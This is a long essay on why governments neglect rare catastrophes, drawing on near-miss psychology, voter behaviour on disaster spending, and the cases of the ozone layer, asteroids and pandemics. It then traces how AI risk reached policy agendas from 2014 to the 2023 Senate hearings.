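Experiments suggest that people often take a near miss as reassurance rather than a warning. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. Participants gave the manager who narrowly escaped failure about the same rating as the one who succeeded. In further studies, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

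In Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin's *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), people with information about a past near miss were also less likely to buy flood insurance, and a second study found a strong effect on evacuation decisions. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, specialists in risk and natural disasters chose less insurance after a near miss too, and some people chose none.

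The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls these readings "resilient" and "vulnerable". If a clump of trees stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may decide that the house is in a safe place (the resilient reading) or that only the trees saved it (the vulnerable one). In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who had read about a near miss without visible damage became more optimistic in general, which seems to be part of why they took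 fewer precautions.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, and behaviour in real storms may differ. Dillon mentions a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents left before the first storm, which hit North Carolina instead, but that evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about the second. Researchers also know little about what happens when a group has to agree on the meaning of a near miss. This is the normal situation in politics, where a company and its critics will usually disagree about whether its safeguards worked or it was lucky.

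### Votes for relief, few for preparedness

Even a public that worries about a danger may not reward a government for reducing it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied this by combining results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with data on disaster damage and two kinds of federal spending, for almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. Relief spending covers losses after a disaster, such as farmers' ruined crops. Preparedness spending pays for work done beforehand, such as flood defences and earthquake planning.

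Their statistical model relates the vote for the president's party in each county to the party's previous vote there and to the county's damage, relief spending and preparedness spending in the three years before the election. It controls for fixed differences between counties and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. In effect, they test whether the party did better than usual in counties that had received more money than usual.

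Relief spending was associated with more votes for the incumbent party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Voters seemed to reward only relief that went directly to individuals, and grants for clearing debris won no votes.

Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment on Healy and Malhotra's estimates. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. The increase cost $6.7 million (1% of $670 million) and, with damage averaging $47.0 billion per cycle, saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, and after allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar. Between 1985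 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The $15 figure is an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if officials chose the most urgent projects first. The explanation for the voting pattern is also uncertain. Voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason. They gave no extra credit for larger projects either. The researchers had no measure of media coverage, and voters may not have heard of the projects.

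Newer surveys contradict the idea that voters do not want disaster prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found that a large majority of Americans favoured more spending on prevention, even at the expense of relief or other programmes, and preferred candidates who offered it. State ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as others. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

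Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, according to Gilens and colleagues. People who had lived through disasters did not favor preparedness more than others did, which casts some doubt on the idea that a catastrophe teaches the public to prepare. Information did affect support. In one experiment, support for a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage varied with the price respondents were shown.

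The two sets of findings can both be right. Voters judge a single project and its price in a ballot measure, but in a presidential election they judge everything the government has done, and can easily overlook a flood that did not happen. In the terms used for public opinion on AI, the public is concerned about prevention, but the issue has little salience.

A disaster elsewhere can make people more concerned about a hidden danger for a time. Experts had warned for years about weak levees in California's Central Valley. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, although most voters in Los Angeles had nothing to gain from it directly. Healy and Malhotra also describe how concern faded in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top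 two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters ranked flood protection first. The questions differed, so concern probably fell by less than the gap between these figures.

### A danger that strikes in one term out of 250

Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The chance that it happens during a four-year presidential term is about 0.4% (1 − 0.999⁴). If 250 presidents in a row ignored the danger, about 249 would leave office without having suffered for it. Over an 80-year life the chance is about 7.7%, which many people would want to insure against.

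Suppose the disaster would cost $10 trillion and a programme costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. Over one term, the country would spend $4 billion to avoid an expected loss of $20 billion. But the president has little electoral incentive to fund the programme, because there is only a 0.2% chance that it prevents the disaster during the term, and even then voters would see only that nothing had happened. If the same $4 billion went on relief, Healy and Malhotra's estimate implies a gain of more than 100,000 votes across the country.

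The calculation assumes the annual risk stays constant. If it instead starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles every year, the chance of disaster is about 1.5% in the first term and 22% in the second. The first president would then have more time to prepare than the successor, but much less reason to do so.

It also covers only one danger. A government facing 100 unrelated dangers of this size has a 33% chance of meeting at least one in a single term. Politicians therefore have a stronger motive to pay for general capacity, such as emergency stockpiles and scientific advice, than for protection against any one danger. Electoral motives are also never the only ones, because some politicians care about their place in history and permanent officials serve for decades.

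### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were drifting into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone, though nobody had yet observed any loss. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

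Public concern came early, probably because the hypothesis linked cancer to spray cans, which most households had. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols before the government acted. Legitimacy was not much of an obstacle either, because the federal government was already responsible for air pollution. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power over substances that might damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most spray cans.

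Governments' difficulty was their capacity to act, since no country could protect the ozone layer alone and CFCs were hard to replace in refrigeration. Interest then declined, as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts. Scientific estimates of eventual ozone loss fell from more than 15% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, and the chemical industry campaigned against further controls. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs.

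In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40% in about a decade. Satellite images of the "ozone hole" soon followed. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the firmest results from flights over Antarctica came out only after the signing. Governments later strengthened the treaty into a full phase-out.

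DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation but accepted international limits in 1986. It was developing substitutes, and it had reason to prefer a rule that covered every producer, since an American rule would leave its foreign competitors unregulated. These motives make the treaty harder to interpret. Wiener notes that the economist Mancur Olson's theory predicts that nobody will provide shared benefits of this kind, so either the theory is wrong or some firms expected to profit from the rules.

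The Montreal Protocol is also weaker evidence that governments can overcome the tragedy of the uncommons than it first appears. Wiener lists it among the successes against the tragedy of the commons. Ozone loss was gradual, instruments could track it, and much of the damage had already happened by 1985. Nobody could see the hole from the ground, but governments could check the measurements, so Colo's result about unverifiable advice did not apply.

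### Asteroids, 1990 to 2005

A large asteroid impact is a purer example of a rare catastrophe. An asteroid one kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact during a four-year presidential term is around 1 in 125,000. No human society has recorded a collision on that scale, but astronomers can estimate how often they occur from craters and observations of the sky.

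Public concern about asteroid impacts was low, and many people found the subject funny. Congress nevertheless asked NASA to study the danger in 1990, a year after an asteroid passed fairly close to Earth. In 1992 a NASA workshop proposed a network of telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not fund it. Legitimacy was also a problem, because scientists from nuclear weapons laboratories wanted to study how to deflect asteroids with explosions, and some astronomers suspected them of looking for work after the Cold War.

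In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the impacts a year in advance, so they were watching through telescopes around the world. Some of the impacts left dark scars as large as the Earth. That week a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find most large asteroids and comets whose orbits cross the Earth's. The comet had harmed nobody, but people could hardly take it as evidence that planets are safe, so in Dillon's terms it was a vulnerable near miss.

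In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least one kilometre across within ten years. It reached the goal two or three years late. In 2005 Congress extended the search to 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA had found only about 40% of them by then, mainly because finding the smaller objects required better telescopes, which Congress was slow to fund.

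State capacity was therefore strong for finding asteroids but weak for stopping them, and NASA did not test deflection on a real asteroid until 2022. Even informed people could assume that nothing would help. Wiener noted that the biologist Jared Diamond, in a 2005 book, treated a collision as "beyond our control", although the search had been running for years and detection is the first step in any defence. The search easily gained legitimacy because it restricted nobody's freedom and suited an agency that already ran telescopes.

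Based on political incentives alone, we would expect the government to have ignored the danger from asteroids entirely. One reason it didn't is that the search for them cost only about $4 million a year for most of its first decade, so a few astronomers, officials and members of Congress could secure the money even if voters didn't care.

### Pandemics, 1976 to 2019

Pandemics are far more likely than asteroid impacts. Influenza caused four pandemics between 1918 and 2009, roughly one every 30 years, which implies a chance of about 13% that one starts in a given four-year term. If rarity were the main reason for neglect, governments would probably have prepared much better for pandemics than for asteroids.

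The United States acted in bursts on dangers the public could not see. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and over 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December. The pandemic never came, and some vaccinated people developed a rare nerve disorder. Posner worried that false alarms in general make the public stop paying attention. Diamond argued that people have to tolerate some false alarms, because a warning system that never gave one would also miss real dangers. Wiener thought Diamond's reasoning was very similar to Posner's weighing of costs and benefits.

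Attention rose again with SARS, a respiratory disease that killed nearly 800 people in 2003, and with the spread of a deadly bird flu. In November 2005 President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion for pandemic influenza, and Congress provided most of it over the following months. The next pandemic, in 2009, was milder than planners had feared. The federal government handed out tens of millions of respirator masks from the national stockpile that year and had not fully replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. Federal grants for hospital preparedness fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020.

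Congress responded to Ebola with another round of emergency money, approving about $5.4 billion at the end of 2014. The White House later set up an office for global health security, which the next administration closed in 2018 by merging its staff into other teams. In 2016 Congress took seven months to agree on money for the Zika virus.

Pandemic preparedness was a legitimate role for government throughout this period, because controlling infectious disease is one of government's oldest tasks. The public was concerned about it only during outbreaks. State capacity was the more persistent problem, because maintaining it takes money every year. Vaccines expire, trained staff leave, and a laboratory that loses its budget for three years may not exist when the next virus appears. By contrast, an asteroid catalogue stays useful for decades, and a refrigerator factory that has switched to a new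 gas will not switch back.

A country's capacity was also hard to judge. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness, but Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans.

### What the successes shared, and how far three cases can take us

The ozone treaty and the asteroid search had several advantages that pandemic preparedness had only in part.

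| | Ozone layer | Asteroids | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Ozone above a given place | Share of large objects found | Cases, but only once an outbreak has begun |
| Trusted agency | National and international scientific bodies, including NASA | NASA | Health agencies, though false alarms damaged trust in them |
| Cost of the remedy | Affordable once substitutes were in sight | A few million dollars a year for the first search | Billions of dollars, with no end date |
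| Opponents | Chemical producers, until the largest changed sides | Hardly any | Few open opponents, but many rivals for the money |
| How long the remedy lasts | Decades | Decades | A few years without renewal |

Measurement probably mattered most, because it let governments check warnings for themselves and gave legislators a target to write into a treaty or law. The comparison with pandemics suggests that a remedy is more likely to succeed if it can continue after interest fades.

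Public concern seems to have mattered less than the three tests imply. It helped restrict CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, but a small group of specialists and officials sustained the search for asteroids with very little public concern. Specialists can do this when a remedy is cheap and hurts no one. CFC producers could sell a different gas, and no industry earns money from asteroids. Companies that build advanced AI resemble the CFC producers before they had substitutes, so specialists would find it much harder to win limits on them without public concern.

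Three cases cannot establish any of this firmly. Ozone and asteroids are well known partly because governments did something about them. Wiener criticised Diamond for the opposite selection, studying mostly societies that had collapsed, because without both failures and successes nobody can tell which factors made the difference. Adding pandemics helps a little. But even if each of the table's five features were simply present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and three cases can show at most three of them. The features also affect one another. For example, DuPont's opposition weakened as substitutes became more promising, so low cost and lack of opponents may be a single advantage counted twice.

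The comparison leaves out dangers that no official ever took up, which leave few records. A fairer test would start with everything specialists were warning about in a given year and follow each danger forward, including those that turned out to be harmless. Posner's 2004 book would provide a small first sample. It concentrated on abrupt climate change, particle accelerator accidents, attacks with engineered pathogens, and asteroids, which were politically the easiest of the four.

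## 2014 to 2022: AI reaches government as an economic matter

Hardly any government had an AI strategy when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, but dozens had one by 2020. Most of these strategies presented AI as a source of growth and a contest between countries, while the catastrophe Bostrom warned of remained a subject for specialists.

### AlphaGo and the fear of falling behind

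In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in Seoul. Many experts had expected this to take another ten years. Perry and Uuk call the match a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into spending heavily on science. They note that the match caused much discussion of AI's future, especially in China.

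The match meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, and because it was broadcast live, officials and the public learned the result at the same time. But it injured nobody, so it could only draw attention to a possible future harm, and people disagreed about what that harm was. A reader of Bostrom might worry that a machine had outplayed a champion with moves its makers had not foreseen, while an official in Beijing or Seoul might worry that a foreign company was leading in a technology with commercial and military uses.

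Officials who feared falling behind in AI could turn to familiar remedies, such as research grants and scholarships, which ministries already knew how to provide. In the terms of Kingdon's three streams, specialists had very few ready solutions for a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Few ministers could have budgeted for the proposals Perry and Uuk review, which include a complete halt to research on general AI, a treaty, a worldwide search for secret projects, and a limited AI that would watch over the world to stop anyone building a more powerful one.

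In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. AlphaGo's matches probably added urgency to an interest that had been growing since about 2012, when AI systems began to improve quickly at recognising images and speech. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top Chinese Go player, only two months before the plan was published, which is too little time for a government to write one, and Canada had already published a national strategy in March.

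### What US agencies counted as a problem

The most detailed evidence on how the US government defined AI comes from *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), by Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University. Schiff studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key documents on AI. They included strategies, technical reports, requests for information and international agreements, and nearly all came from the executive branch.

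Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by which policy problems and solutions they mentioned and whether they cited an indicator or a focusing event. He then classed most of the labels as either "traditional" (growth, security or technical progress) or "transformative" (social and ethical harm). A middle group of "hybrid" problems and solutions included privacy, safety and trust, which agencies often valued as ways to encourage people to use AI. He gave each document equal weight so that long ones would not dominate the results.

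Nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional focusing event, but only ten mentioned a transformative one such as a scandal or a protest. By 2020 newspapers had reported wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, hiring software that favoured men, and self-driving car crashes, but very few of these incidents appeared in the documents. The documents did mention games, which Schiff labels separately. In 2019, for example, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cited chess and Go as fields in which AI had surpassed humans.

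Agencies mentioned the risk of missing AI's benefits more often than any other problem. This and the next three most-mentioned problems made up 44% of all mentions of problems. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment (making AI systems act on human values) made up about 16%. The solutions followed the same pattern, with government-industry cooperation, research and adoption, access to data, and training accounting for 53% of mentions.

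Schiff found that 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics and 59 discussed innovation, but innovation was the main theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Agencies tended to put ethical aims in their introductions and say less about them when they reached specific measures. Schiff suggests that officials preferred problems with a technical fix, such as privacy, and avoided those that would require large social reforms. Agencies also interpreted ethics through their existing duties. The road safety agency, for example, could easily take on the safety of self-driving cars but had no way to address inequality.

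These figures don't directly measure attention to catastrophic risk. Schiff put "expert concerns" in the traditional group, so a famous scientist's warning would have raised the 96% figure, though he reports that warnings from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. When agencies mentioned safety, they could mean reliable software or fewer car crashes. The clearest evidence that catastrophic risk got little attention is that Schiff left artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks, out of his analysis because it had fewer than 63 mentions. The 16 problems he kept had 4,689 mentions in total, so general AI had at most about 1.3% as many.

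In an October 2016 report, White House officials agreed with the prevailing view among industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term fears about it should have little effect on current policy. The British government was an exception, writing in its national AI strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk of general AI whose aims did not match those of humans. Most of the strategy, however, was about investment, skills and adoption.

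Schiff did all the coding himself, and another reader might have drawn the categories differently. The study also leaves out hearings, lobbying and private meetings, so a member of Congress could have worried about catastrophe without mentioning it in these documents.

### Whether Congress followed the public

The 63 documents Schiff studied contained many calls for public participation but few plans for it. Only 13 mentioned public opinion as something to consider. He next studied whether the public influenced elected politicians.

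Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million tweets using the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019. He compared them with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used lists of keywords to identify three issue frames, which presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition between countries. He then tested whether members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

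| Issue frame | Public messages | Messages from Congress | Rise in messages from Congress when public messages were one standard deviation higher | Chance of an estimate this large if there were no real link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 189,640 | 187 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

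A message could belong to more than one frame or to none. In the other direction, a similar rise in messages from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more messages from the public.

This comparison looks at events within a single week, so it cannot show who moved first. Schiff therefore also used vector autoregression, a method that predicts several quantities from their own recent past and from one another's. With two weeks of history, the equation for Congress is:

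Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + p₁Pₜ₋₁ + p₂Pₜ₋₂ + n₁Nₜ₋₁ + n₂Nₜ₋₂ + error

C is the number of messages from Congress, P the number from the public, N the number of newspaper articles and t the week. The public and the newspaper each have an equation of the same form. The computer chooses the values of a, b, p and n that fit the data best. If p₁ and p₂ are clearly above zero, last week's public messages help predict this week's messages from Congress, after allowing for what Congress and the newspaper were already doing. The researcher can then add an artificial jump to one series and trace its effects through all three equations over the next few weeks.

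The results agreed with the simpler comparison. Public messages came before messages from Congress on AI in general and on innovation, and accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. Schiff did not find that the public clearly led on ethics or competition, and found no sign that Congress led the public.

The public can post about an AI event before Congress does without influencing what Congress posts. Suppose a company announces a large AI laboratory on a Friday, and enthusiasts post about it at once, while members of Congress post on Monday, after their staff have drafted something. The public would appear to lead Congress in the equation, even though members would have posted the same messages without the enthusiasts' posts. Adding one newspaper's articles removes part of this problem, but only for events that the newspaper covered. Schiff warns against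 a causal reading for this reason, and his models also leave out elections and focusing events.

Schiff thinks the people who used the hashtag differed from the academics and campaigners who focus on AI ethics, and they surely differed from most voters too. The estimate for ethics was 13.1%, not far below the one for innovation, but Congress posted only about two messages a week on ethics, too few for a firm conclusion.

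Between 2017 and 2019, the share of Congress's messages about AI that used the ethics frame grew from almost none to about half. Among the public, it grew only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have got much of their interest in ethics from other sources, perhaps the press, where the frame was already common, or campaigners and researchers. This suggests that a concern about AI can reach the governmental agenda without being a leading concern of the public. The study did not track catastrophic risk separately, so it cannot show whether that concern was reaching the agenda in the same way.

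### Stories and expert information

An experiment can test cause directly because the researcher decides who receives a message. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They wanted to know whether legislators pay more attention to facts or to stories when the subject is technical.

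Schiff and Schiff sent the emails in late 2021 and randomly assigned each office one of six versions. Some emails offered a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type came in two forms, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Another described the growing rivalry between the United States and China. They then recorded who clicked on a link and who registered for or attended an online seminar that December.

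Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. Offices responded more in states with well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Emails about ethical issues did as well as emails about economic ones, and the result did not depend on party.

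Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the difference in engagement very probably came from the emails. But clicking on a link is a small commitment, and a staff member may have clicked instead of the legislator. The experiment measured the first few minutes of attention, not whether an office was still interested in AI a month later or whether the legislator went on to sponsor a bill.

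The result is mixed for people worried about catastrophic risk. State legislators were open to ethical concerns about AI when federal agencies were writing mostly about innovation, and they did not need to be experts to take an interest. However, the story about Williams works because something had already happened to a real person, and nobody can yet tell such a story about losing control of AI. The story about China is a more useful precedent because much of the loss it describes also lies in the future, but it has a recognisable rival, which makes that loss easier to imagine.

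### How Germans divided up the subject

The emphasis on growth extended beyond the United States. *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, by Lemke, Trein and Varone, examines how German politicians, ministries, interest groups and newspapers described AI between November 2017 and November 2019, the year before and the year after Germany adopted its national AI strategy. The paper draws on 6,421 coded statements: 2,081 from parliamentary debates, 3,762 from comments on the planned strategy, and 578 from two national newspapers.

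They assigned each statement to an established policy field, such as health or transport, and mapped which speakers connected AI to which fields. Most treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation, while consumer protection, labour and education appeared less often. Firms, business associations and scientists, who were prominent in the government's consultation, linked AI to technology and commerce. Citizens' groups were less active in the consultation than business and mostly raised different issues, so the two sides seldom argued with each other.

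Beyond that common ground, ministries and parties tended to see AI as part of whatever they already worked on. In newspapers, the health ministry talked about AI in health and the transport ministry about AI in transport. In parliament, the Greens connected AI to the environment, the Left to civil rights and social welfare, and the right-wing Alternative für Deutschland to crime. The governing parties kept closer to the national strategy, which emphasized education and business.

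Lemke and colleagues also measured how closely each group's attention to the various fields matched the emphasis in the strategy. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the consultation scored 0.9, the newspapers 0.77 and parliament 0.51. The strategy therefore most resembled the consultation, the debate in which business was strongest. This does not prove that business wrote the strategy, because people who comment on a government plan are likely to discuss the subjects the government has raised.

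Lemke and colleagues worry that a government cannot steer a subject that everyone defines differently. Some evidence suggests that the confusion was temporary. *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2023) found that the debates in different places were becoming more alike over the same two years.

Dividing a subject among existing ministries works especially poorly for a danger that belongs to none of them. A health ministry can deal with faulty diagnostic software, and a transport ministry with self-driving cars, but neither would naturally take on the risk of losing control of AI. The study cannot show how often Germans raised that risk, because none of the policy fields on its list covered it.

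Europe did take some risks from AI seriously in these years. Germany helped shape the law that the European Commission proposed in 2021, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and bans on a few. The proposal mainly addressed threats to people's safety and rights from particular uses, such as deciding who gets a job. It did little to address the possibility that a very capable general system might be dangerous whatever its users intended.

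### A danger without an organised public

In 2019, Perry and Uuk suggested why catastrophic risk from AI had remained a specialist concern. It seemed to them to fit Peter May's category of "policies without publics", because the danger was remote, abstract and uncertain, and addressing it would be costly.

This was their judgement rather than a measurement. It fits the little evidence there is, such as how rarely general AI appeared in Schiff's documents. They also cited estimates of $9 million to $20 million in spending on AI risk. By comparison, Germany increased its AI budget by €2 billion in December 2020 as part of a plan to stimulate the economy during the pandemic.

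They put most of their remedies as questions for further research. These included how to create interest groups, how to describe the danger so that it seemed less remote, and how to find indicators that politicians would care about, such as the pace of technical progress or the spread of autonomous weapons. They also suggested that advocates could try to create temporary bodies to investigate the subject, or an advisory body that would make later policies easier to adopt. They thought that a nationalist government would probably reject a larger role for the United Nations, but might accept an agreement with one other country to prevent accidents.

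Perry and Uuk also considered using past failures of AI products, such as those the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed in 2018, to draw attention to larger dangers. They saw that this could backfire by giving AI a bad name too early or by producing ineffective rules. A list of clumsy errors might also persuade people that AI is too weak to be dangerous.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had already gained attention by changing their language. Their warnings about "armed quadcopters" got little press coverage, but they got a great deal when they called the same devices "slaughterbots" and released a short film about them. Perry and Uuk thought that advocates might have to accept such methods, but wondered about their long-term effect on the field. A frightening film can attract attention but also make officials less willing to trust the researchers who need to persuade them.

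Perry and Uuk were also concerned about opposition. They drew on work by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks and had warned in 2018 that people with a financial interest in AI might cast doubt on the danger, as tobacco companies did with the link between smoking and cancer. His warning about motives is reasonable, but the evidence for the two dangers differed. When tobacco companies were spreading doubt, researchers had already counted many cases of lung cancer among smokers. Nobody had comparable data on advanced AI in 2019, so a person with no money at stake could also doubt that it would cause a catastrophe.

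Perry and Uuk also argued that even once a policy on AI risk is adopted, it is hard to give it a clear objective or tell whether it is working, because the risk is complex and much of it has not happened yet. Noise pollution, by contrast, is easy to identify and measure, so a government can set a limit and check whether people obey it.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The US Congress can pass a law on a subject with no public constituency, as it did in 2022 with global catastrophic risk. That June, the two senior members of the Senate homeland security committee, Republican Rob Portman of Ohio and Democrat Gary Peters of Michigan, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The bill defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide.

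The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks over the next 30 years, with expert estimates of how likely they are and how much damage they would do. It covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The two officials must also plan how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

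No popular movement was behind any of this. Congress put the text into the annual defence bill, which runs to thousands of pages and which both parties regard as essential. The House passed the bill by 350 votes to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11, and President Biden signed it on 23 December 2022. These votes are weak evidence of support for the act, because hardly any member would have rejected the whole defence budget over a few pages on catastrophic risk.

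The act needed very little public concern to pass. Its legitimacy was easy to establish because the government already planned for disasters and Covid-19 was a recent memory. It required little state capacity because the government only had to study the dangers and make plans. Like the search for asteroids, it cost little and gave no industry a reason to object. A law limiting what AI companies could build would have had none of these advantages.

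The first assessment was due within a year. The research organisation RAND carried it out for the two agencies and published it in October 2024, about ten months late. May's theory would predict this kind of delay.

RAND's researchers devoted a chapter to AI, one of the six dangers they assessed. They could use physical evidence to estimate how often large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions occur, but they had no comparable record for AI. They judged that AI could make other catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war and pandemics, and that the size of the risk was very uncertain. Congress therefore had an official statement that the danger deserved attention, but no number it could use as an indicator. The act requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is much less suitable for AI than for supervolcanoes.

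## Late 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT, expert warnings and the first AI safety summit

On 30 November 2022, three weeks before the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in everyday language. Within a year, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable AI models at a summit in England.

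The British government now took AI risks much more seriously than it had a few years earlier. In 2018, a House of Lords committee wrote that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The next year Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed.

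### ChatGPT and the call for a pause

ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023. For many it was their first direct experience of an advanced AI system, and unlike AlphaGo it could attempt many kinds of mental work. This helped with the test of public concern, but only indirectly, because seeing the program write a passable essay did not show anyone whether a later system might escape human control. Much of the early alarm was about other things. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) describes worries about students cheating and jobs being lost, and a lawyer who filed a brief containing cases that a chatbot had invented.

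On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They also asked governments for new regulatory authorities, a certification system, and rules on who would be liable for harm caused by AI.

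No leading laboratory paused, but the letter gave journalists a dramatic story. It also supplied what Deborah Stone called a causal story, in which any future disaster would result from decisions by a few companies and not from an accident. It therefore helped raise public concern and, to a lesser degree, legitimacy. Within days, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues objected in a published reply and asked for attention to concrete present harms instead.

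The letter had little immediate effect on the British government. In a policy paper published a week later, ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate the models behind systems like ChatGPT. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in Parliament and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee in 2018, called the government's plan "toothless exhortation".

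### May 2023: a Senate hearing and a one-sentence statement

On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke the rules. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate and pleading for regulation.

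The hearing mainly helped with legitimacy, because the best-known AI company had conceded that the matter was government's business. Extinction was still an awkward subject. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. In July the same subcommittee heard more direct warnings from Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

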